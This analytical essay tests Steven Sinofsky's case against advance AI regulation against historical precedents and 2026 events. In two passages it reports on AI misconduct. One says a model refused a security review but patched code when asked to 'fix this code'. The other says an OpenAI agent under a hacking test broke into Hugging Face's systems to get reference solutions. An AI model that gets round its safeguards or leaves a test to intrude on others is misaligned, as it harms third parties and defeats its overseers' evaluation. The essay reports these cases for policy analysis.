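The controls did serve one purpose by delaying the spread of strong encryption abroad, though outsiders cannot tell how much the intelligence gained was worth. Even so, the case is the best historical evidence Sinofsky has for premise 4, his claim that rules made in advance block benefits. It fits premise 2 poorly, because here the government did try to control an invention.

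Sinofsky compares the 10^26 compute threshold for AI to the old limits on the number of bits in exported encryption keys, and he considers every hard-coded limit a mistake. But the encryption limit decided what a company could sell abroad, while the compute threshold only triggered a report, and the Secretary of Commerce could replace the number. If nobody updated it, some developers would file needless reports and the government might miss a dangerous model trained with less compute, but no customer would have received a deliberately weakened product.

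Being able to revise a threshold helps little if officials do it late, as they did with encryption. They did better with computers. For decades, the United States required licences to export computers above a certain speed, measured in operations per second. Sinofsky overlooks this when he writes that many in government would have loved to treat computers as "weapons" or "munitions" but fortunately did not. For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, officials raised the limit from 7 billion operations per second in 1996 to 190 billion in 2002. Manufacturers complained that it was always out of date, and in 1999 Apple advertised a new desktop computer as a weapon in the government's eyes. Sinofsky is right that such thresholds go out of date, but the computer industry flourished despite this one.

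### Encryption without privacy

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, disputes the usual account of the end of the export controls as a victory for privacy. In *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (2024), she calls the relaxation an important win but says that its legacy was "to trade privacy for encryption".

Whittaker argues that the activists won partly because powerful technology companies wanted the same thing. Online shopping needed encryption to protect payments. But in 1997 the Clinton administration had also endorsed advertising as the way to fund the internet, without limiting how companies could track people. Companies quickly encrypted transactions, while the large email providers left PGP out of their standard service. As an example of the result, she cites Jessica Burgess, a Nebraska mother who went to prison for helping her daughter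 get an abortion, after Meta gave police their unencrypted messages.

Whittaker does not want the controls back, and she accepts that a government-approved cipher with a back door would have been worse. Her criticism therefore doesn't undermine Sinofsky's case against restricting encryption. It does weaken premise 3, that markets and engineers can be relied on to deal with harms, because companies were free to protect people's messages but had a commercial reason not to.

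Whittaker's evidence is also relevant to essay 243, where Sinofsky cites encryption as a case of government abuse. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described a programme called BULLRUN for getting data from technology companies and undermining encryption. The NSA allegedly paid the security company RSA $10 million to put a weakness in its software. This supports Sinofsky's distrust of the government, but Whittaker dates the programme to 2000, just after the controls ended, so the NSA did not need a licensing regime to abuse its power.

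### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two AI models made by Anthropic. Fable 5 was open to the public, with safeguards against hacking. It was based on Mythos 5, a more powerful model available only to vetted organisations. The department's letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic employees in the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

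The cause was a discovery by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Fable refused their request to review code for security issues but wrote patches when they asked it to "fix this code". A model must find a security hole to patch it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for holes. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review the finding, argued that defenders need this ability. She suggested a new T-shirt, with "fix this code" on one side and "this shirt is a munition" on the other.

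The legal theory that remote use of software is an export was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that it was not. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under the controls, but the letter was based on the assumption that the department already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

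David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the government's version of events, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). He said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the flaw made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic answered that the technique had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. About 100 security professionals signed a letter making the same point and naming a Chinese model among the alternatives. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls entirely. Anthropic restored access the next day, according to its post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

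In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), Michael Aaron Cody compares the episode with the encryption controls and argues that software, unlike chips, cannot be contained, because anyone can send a trained model as a file in seconds. This is a good argument about open-weight models, but it applies poorly to Fable, which ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, so the order took effect within hours. The real similarity is that users could get much the same product from another supplier, as foreign buyers of encryption had done.

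The episode supports Sinofsky's fear of officials who act quickly on a danger they barely understand. It gives less support to his view that existing law is enough for AI, because the department relied on a 2018 statute and older regulations that gave officials wide discretion and Anthropic no standard to meet. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should write a proper framework, and Anthropic wants a statutory process through which the government could block unsafe models. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that AI executives who had funded the push for deregulation were also asking for formal rules. Sinofsky could fairly reply that big developers benefit from such rules.

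The weakness of this order also doesn't show that there was no danger. The Amazon technique did not unlock Mythos's most powerful abilities, which included finding several vulnerabilities and combining them into an attack on its own. Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* discusses an order Trump had signed ten days before the controls. It argues that Mythos disproved the case of people who had opposed regulation because they thought models would never become so powerful.

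In Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, the journalist Mike Masnick accused venture capitalists who support Trump of hypocrisy. He wrote that they had warned that President Biden would shut down powerful models, but cheered or kept quiet when Trump did it. He named Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z. In 2024, Horowitz had said that governments should regulate problems when they start to happen, and compared anticipating them to outlawing cars because somebody might build one that went 500 miles an hour. Masnick found no public sign that either man regretted backing Trump.

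Neither article names Sinofsky, and his own writing gives little reason to include him. He published nothing in his newsletter between 11 March and 11 July 2026, which covers the whole episode. But in July, under the same administration, he criticised the case for government intervention on distillation, and in September he criticised government control of AI.

### The case against Microsoft

In May 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft under the Sherman Act, the antitrust law of 1890. Windows ran on more than nine in ten PCs. Software companies wrote programs for Windows because it had the most users, and those programs drew more people to Windows. Netscape's web browser threatened this advantage because developers might one day write programs that ran in the browser on any operating system.

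The government argued that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly by stopping PC makers from removing its browser, Internet Explorer, and by making deals with internet providers to shut Netscape out. It said Microsoft had also threatened to cancel the Macintosh version of Office unless Apple favoured Internet Explorer. In June 2000 the trial judge ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for everything else, including Office.

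A year later an appeals court unanimously upheld the central finding, that Microsoft had illegally maintained a monopoly, but threw out the breakup because the trial judge had held no proper hearing on the remedy and had talked to reporters during the case. The Justice Department then settled. Under terms that a new judge approved in 2002, Microsoft had to let PC makers promote rival software, tell other developers how their programs could connect to Windows, and license the protocols Windows used to communicate with servers. The court extended the settlement several times before it expired in May 2011.

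European regulators went further. In 2004 the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to offer Windows without its media player and to give rival server makers technical information. When Microsoft failed to comply, the Commission imposed further fines totalling more than €1 billion. In 2009 Microsoft settled a separate case about browsers by promising to show European Windows users a screen for choosing one.

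Sinofsky was running Windows when Microsoft broke its promise to the European Commission to offer users a choice of browsers. An update to Windows 7 left out the choice screen, and about 15 million users did not see it between May 2011 and July 2012. Microsoft blamed a technical error. Its board counted the lapse against both Sinofsky and the chief executive, Steve Ballmer, when it set their bonuses, and the Commission fined the company €561 million in March 2013. Sinofsky could take this as evidence that even a simple rule is hard to build into a complicated product. Regulators could conclude that they should not rely on a company to report on its own compliance, as the Commission had done with Microsoft.

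Sinofsky introduces himself in the 2023 essay as an executive who "long experienced the impact of regulation on innovation", but he does not mention the antitrust case. The case would be weak evidence against rules made in advance, because the courts applied a century-old law to conduct that had already occurred, which is the approach he recommends for AI. If the case did great damage to Microsoft, enforcement after the fact is harsher than he describes, and if it worked well, he should give the government some of the credit for what followed.

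Some people argue that without legal scrutiny, Microsoft could have used Windows to hold back Google, which was founded four months after the antitrust suit began. Bill Gates said in 2019 that without the distraction of the case, people would be using Microsoft's phone software instead of Android. He meant this as a complaint, but the public was not necessarily worse off. The effect of the case is hard to prove, because Internet Explorer still had more than 90 per cent of the browser market in the early 2000s, and Microsoft made many mistakes with phones that had nothing to do with the courts.

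An older case, the government's antitrust suit against IBM, is more awkward for Sinofsky's story about IBM and databases. As the government prepared the suit in the late 1960s, IBM decided to sell its software separately from its computers. Many historians think this decision helped create the independent software industry in which Microsoft grew up, although they disagree about how much the threat of the suit influenced the decision.

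The Microsoft case also shows the drawback of waiting. Netscape agreed to be bought by AOL about six months after the suit began, years before any remedy took effect. Partly because cases like this took so long, the European Union passed the Digital Markets Act in 2022, which imposes duties on the largest platforms in advance, including a duty to offer a browser choice screen.

### Brad Smith and the regulation of milk

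Brad Smith went through the same disputes as Sinofsky but came to nearly the opposite view of AI regulation. He became Microsoft's general counsel in 2002, negotiated many of its antitrust settlements and is now its president. In 2023 he proposed that governments license the most powerful AI models. In October 2026 he complained that milk is more regulated than AI (Leong, 2026, *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI*), and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for an emergency brake.

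Sinofsky could answer that Microsoft, like IBM in his database story, is large enough to afford the rules. That does not make Smith wrong.

The milk comparison supports both men's arguments. American cities cleaned up their milk supply after contaminated milk had sickened and killed many children, so the rules followed a known harm, as premise 2 requires. But a new dairy today has to meet those rules before it sells any milk, even though it has never made anyone ill.

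## Whether AI is unlike the earlier technologies

*Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk* (Revell, 2026) reports that Brad Smith compares AI with milk and washing machines. Sinofsky compares it with microprocessors, databases and spreadsheets. Each man uses a set of past cases, called a reference class, to predict how AI will turn out, and his choice of class almost entirely determines his prediction. Premise 5 amounts to the claim that Sinofsky chose a good reference class.

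Any new technology belongs to many classes. AI is software, and governments have mostly left software alone, with good results. It can also injure people who never chose to use it, as steam boilers and cars can, and governments eventually regulated those heavily. Counting more cases doesn't settle which class is right, because someone must first decide which cases count, and lists of past panics tend to leave out the alarms that proved correct. A better test is whether AI shares the features that made the earlier cases turn out as they did. Spreadsheet errors were tolerable because someone usually looked at the result before acting on it, the firm that made the mistake usually bore the loss, and anyone could correct the sheet afterwards. The spreadsheet is a good guide to AI products that have those features.

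*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. For each technology, Vermeer considers how much money and equipment its developers needed, how serious the security risks were, whether people agreed about those risks, and whether there was anything physical that a government could control. None of the four matches AI as a whole. AI that could do broad harm, is expensive to build and depends on equipment that inspectors can monitor might suit an international regime like the nuclear one. Low-risk AI might suit light rules like the internet's, and dangerous AI that many people can obtain is closer to genetic engineering. Vermeer advises caution about copying the encryption controls, and Sinofsky agrees. Vermeer chose the four cases mainly because influential people were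 already proposing them as models, so they are not a random sample either.

### The replies of 2023

Two technology writers answered Sinofsky's essay soon after it appeared. Ian Betteridge called the idea that innovation is always good and that nobody should regulate it a Silicon Valley myth. Heer (2023) quotes him at length in *On Steven Sinofsky’s Post on Regulating A.I*. Betteridge pointed out that hardly any field of research is free of rules. He wrote that you would struggle to get a permit for an experimental reactor in the middle of a city, and that doing experimental chemistry in your garage would break the law. He thought such rules were entirely justified, even though they stifle innovation.

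His examples are slightly inaccurate. Much home chemistry is legal, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has run a licensed reactor in the city of Cambridge since 1958. But the reactor helps his argument more than it hurts it, because the licence let the research go ahead. The licensing is also awkward for premise 2, because Congress required licences for private reactors in 1954, before the United States had any commercial nuclear plants. Lawmakers knew what an atomic bomb could do, but they had no record of accidents at power stations.

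Sinofsky stated that there were no AI products in the market and hence no problems. Nick Heer, who writes the blog Pixel Envy, replied in *Managing 'A.I.' Risks* (2023) that companies such as OpenAI were already selling access to biased models. He also described a "neat rhetorical trick" in which it is too early to regulate a young industry, as Sinofsky says of AI, and too late once the industry's giants can afford to lobby over every clause, as with data privacy. He accepted that both claims are true, but he thought waiting was the worse mistake, provided that officials could adjust early rules quickly. That is a big condition, because officials were slow to adjust the encryption limits. Heer agreed with Sinofsky that an executive order was the wrong way to make such rules.

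Heer also complained that "AI" is too vague a term to regulate, since it covers chatbots, facial recognition and self-driving cars. Sinofsky had made nearly the same complaint about the executive order, whose definition of AI would have included a 1981 spreadsheet that gave advice on buying stocks. If they are right, premise 5 has to be judged separately for each kind of AI, since AI that drafts letters may resemble the word processor while AI that breaks into computers does not.

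### Boilers, genes and reactors

Steamboats are an old example of a technology that governments regulated too weakly. Owners competed on speed, and boilers often burst. In April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed an inspection law that year, but the law did not define a safe boiler, and local judges appointed inspectors of very uneven quality. In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* burned on the Hudson, killing at least 70 people, and Congress then required pressure tests for boilers and licences for pilots and engineers. Even so, in 1865 the *Sultana*, badly overloaded and running on a poorly repaired boiler, blew up near Memphis and killed perhaps 1,700 people, most of them soldiers returning from prison camps. Congress created a central inspection service in 1871.

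Premise 2 fits this history well because every law followed a disaster. Premise 3 does not fit well, because competition made the boats more dangerous and the market took decades to do what inspectors eventually did.

Regulation of genetic engineering, by contrast, began before anyone had been hurt. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines for the research it funded. It relaxed them from the late 1970s as the experiments proved safer than people had feared, and American regulators approved insulin from modified bacteria in 1982. Officials had acted early but changed their minds in time, and the industry flourished. Premise 4 gives little reason to expect that outcome, even if Sinofsky could call the original fear a panic. It helped that the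 biologists themselves had asked for the pause and that most of them depended on the same source of funding.

Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, was asked before a Canadian parliamentary committee about people who worried about earlier technologies. In his answer, published by openparliament.ca, he agreed that many of them were wrong, but said that nuclear weapons turned out to be real and that we treat them very differently from the internet. Controls on these weapons have worked better than people expected. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and Vermeer counts ten that have ever acquired it, one of which, South Africa, gave it up. However, inspectors can look for the enriched uranium or plutonium that bombs need. Training an AI model takes scarce chips, but once the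 model exists, anyone can copy it.

Sinofsky draws his own lesson from nuclear technology, writing that the United States has plenty of warheads and few nuclear power plants, and that "the choice to deploy physics in this manner was entirely that of the government". This is only partly true. The country has more than 90 working reactors, the most in the world. The government promoted nuclear power as well as restricting it, and in 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability for accidents so that private firms would build plants. Regulation did make later plants slower and more expensive to build, but high interest rates and weaker growth in demand for electricity also hurt them. New orders had largely stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

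Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, also draws on nuclear power, but to argue for rules. In *Why is the question no longer whether government regulates AI but how?*, he worries that an AI industry with no rules will have its own Chernobyl or Three Mile Island, after which people will tolerate far less risk. The timing of the American reactor orders weakens his analogy too, though Italy voted against nuclear power the year after Chernobyl and closed its plants.

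### Systems that act on their own

Bourgon mainly argued that AI is "different in kind" because a system that can do the sort of thinking people do could automate the work of automation itself. Sinofsky thinks AI is a tool, a view he defends most fully in essay 232. He argues that every tool adds a layer of abstraction, which lets people get a result without handling the details underneath. They can still understand their work, as a carpenter who uses a nail gun still understands roofing. His university was among the first to let students take a computer science degree without physics or electrical engineering, and sceptics wrongly said that such students would never truly understand computers.

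This is a good answer to people who fear that users will lose touch with their own work, but a poor one to Bourgon, because the carpenter decides where the nails go. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agent's hacking ability. According to Hugging Face's account, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*, OpenAI was running the test on its own infrastructure. As far as Hugging Face could tell, the agent inferred that the company might hold material for the test, including reference solutions, and went to get it.

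A test could also go wrong through a simple mistake. If a developer tells a model it is in a simulation, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet, the model could attack a real company's computers as if they were part of the exercise.

Software had acted against its maker's intentions before, as the Morris worm did in 1988. But the worm followed steps its author had written, while the OpenAI agent chose its own target, which makes it hard to describe as a nail gun. Sinofsky would still be right to say that people design these tests and that the companies running them are responsible for the result.

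Sinofsky has repeatedly objected to describing AI in human terms. He titled essay 242 "Armageddon by Anthropomorphism", and wrote in 2025 that treating AI as human had been bad for the field. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of superhuman AI, partly supports his objection. It says that thinking of AI as a person and thinking of it as a "mere machine" have both produced bad predictions. The second habit once led people to insist that no computer could draw a picture that humans would find beautiful. An agent can pick the wrong target without having human feelings, so the dispute over words matters less than either side suggests.

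Self-driving cars are the closest test of Sinofsky's views on machines that act for themselves. In 2023 he wrote that there was "absolutely no doubt" they were safer than human drivers and that regulation was holding them back in San Francisco. A month earlier, a car run by Cruise had dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet there, and California had suspended the company's permits after accusing it of withholding information. Its rival Waymo kept operating under the same permit system, expanded to more cities, and has since reported far fewer injuries per mile than human drivers. So he was probably right about the technology, at least as Waymo runs it. But requiring permits in advance did not stop Waymo, and it let the state quickly take an unsafe operator off the road.

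### Harm that cannot be undone

Waiting to see what goes wrong is sensible when someone can repair the damage. Suppose that 19 alarms in 20 are false and that each precaution means a loss of 1 unit. If ignoring a true alarm means a loss of 10 units, the expected loss from ignoring every alarm is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 units each, so the precaution isn't worthwhile. If ignoring a true alarm means a loss of 1,000 units, the expected loss is 50 units each, and the precaution is worthwhile. A long record of false alarms about calculators and typewriters is therefore a weak reason to ignore an alarm about a technology whose worst failure is an engineered epidemic, even if that alarm is also probably false.

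Sinofsky would dispute how much is lost by taking precautions, because he thinks early rules prevent enormously valuable innovations. The usual objection to the precautionary principle, and a fair one, is that anyone who invents a large enough harm can use it to justify any restriction. People who want rules therefore have to give some evidence that the harm is possible, and choose precautions that do little damage if the fear turns out to be wrong.

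Sinofsky's direct reply in 2023 was that the dangers listed in the executive order were not new. "The internet already does all these things," he wrote of dangers such as weapons design and automated hacking, and he said the inferior AI models of the day did too. He wondered how anyone had ever been allowed to publish an encyclopaedia, and added that every advance in computing had been useful to people building weapons. This argument was reasonable when a chatbot mostly repeated what a search would find, but it is weaker now because AI, unlike an encyclopaedia, can find a flaw in a hospital's software and then break in. It is also hard to reconcile with his statement in the same essay that AI had caused no problems.

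Sinofsky gives a more general reply in Essay 232. He imagines a critic who says that not all tools are harmless and that AI needs more scrutiny sooner, and he answers that the future doesn't wait for everyone to come to a consensus. This answer doesn't address whether the critic is right. It also conflicts with premise 4, because a few early rules could not have blocked a technology that arrives whatever people decide.

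Easy access makes the problem harder. Few people could build a bomb even with the plans, but an attacker can download an open-weight model or rent a closed one. Defenders can get the same models, and Sinofsky argued in 2023 that new companies shut out by regulation might be the ones to build the defences. The security expert Bruce Schneier partly agrees. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), he expects defence to win "eventually, probably", especially for phones, browsers and big internet services that are easy to patch. He is less hopeful about cars, electrical transformers and old banking and airline systems, and thinks there may be a few years of constant hacks first.

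### How fast AI is moving

Growth rates help test Sinofsky's 2023 claim that AI was advancing more slowly than microprocessors or the early web. Under Moore's Law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 1.4-fold a year. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the total computing power of AI chips more than doubles each year.

These numbers aren't directly comparable, because Moore's Law describes a single chip, while Epoch's total covers many chips and so also rises when customers buy more of them. If the average chip became 1.4 times as powerful in a year and the number of chips grew 1.6-fold, the total would grow about 2.2-fold with no change in the pace of Moore's Law.

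A fairer comparison would use the combined power of all PCs. Sinofsky (2026), in *Death of Software. Nah*, recalls the number in use rising from under 100 million to nearly a billion. If that took 15 years, the number of machines grew by about 17 per cent a year. Multiplying this 1.17-fold growth by the 1.41-fold annual growth in power per machine gives total growth of about 1.65-fold a year. By this very rough estimate, the AI build-out is still faster. The early web comes closer, since the number of computers on the internet roughly doubled each year in the mid-1990s.

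Chip counts don't measure what AI can do, either. In March 2025 the evaluation group METR estimated that the length of software tasks leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Nobody can convert that rate into transistor counts, but it gives little support to the claim that AI was the slower technology.

In *Death of Software*, Sinofsky also appears to make a large concession, writing that he has been thinking about how the move to AI "might look like previous transitions but really isn't". He then describes the earlier transitions to the PC, online shopping and streaming. In each, he finds that people who predicted a whole new world were far too optimistic about the timing, and that the old businesses often survived alongside the new ones. He expects AI to change every profession as the spreadsheet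 changed banking. The essay is about whether AI will destroy software companies and does not discuss safety or regulation. Sinofsky does not withdraw premise 5 in this remark, which is hard to reconcile even with the rest of the essay.

The history he tells there is a better reply on speed than his claim about Moore's Law. Online retail took "an entire professional career" to mature, and people had declared Walmart dead long before then. If AI spreads through the economy as slowly, governments will have time to see what goes wrong. But criminals can adopt a new model faster than retailers can, because they have no old systems to replace and don't need a purchasing department's approval.

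### Known problems in 2026

In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It expected the threat to come from improvements to tactics attackers already used.

That is very close to Sinofsky's position in essay 242, that AI makes hacking faster and more widespread but not different in nature. The assessment supports him on attacks by people, but has less on agents that choose their own targets. Speed and scale can also matter a great deal on their own. Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, argues that our systems are built for human rates of thought, and expects the flood of software flaws to spread to "other systems of rules". A tax office that can deal with a hundred loopholes a year may not cope with a hundred a day, even if each is a familiar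 kind.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #181* (2026), calls the events at OpenAI and Hugging Face "our clearest fire alarm yet". Sinofsky ended his 2023 essay by recommending Mowshowitz's section-by-section review of the executive order, although the two disagree about nearly everything else in AI policy. The facts have changed since then, whether or not one shares Mowshowitz's wider fears. Sinofsky argued in 2023 that governments should regulate problems they know about. AI products are now widely used, and Hugging Face has documented how an agent being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. By Sinofsky's standard, this justifies some narrow rules, such as requirements to isolate hacking tests from the internet and to report when a model gets out. Smith's proposals include similar incident reports.

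Sinofsky's remaining answer is that existing law already covers every use of AI. It does cover a criminal who uses an agent to rob a bank, but it covers a break-in like the one at Hugging Face less well. The main American anti-hacking statute punishes intentional access, and a company whose model strays out of a test did not intend the intrusion. The victim could sue for negligence if it found out about the break-in. A 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines these mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. A break-in during a test might not qualify, so a company that kept quiet about one might break no law.
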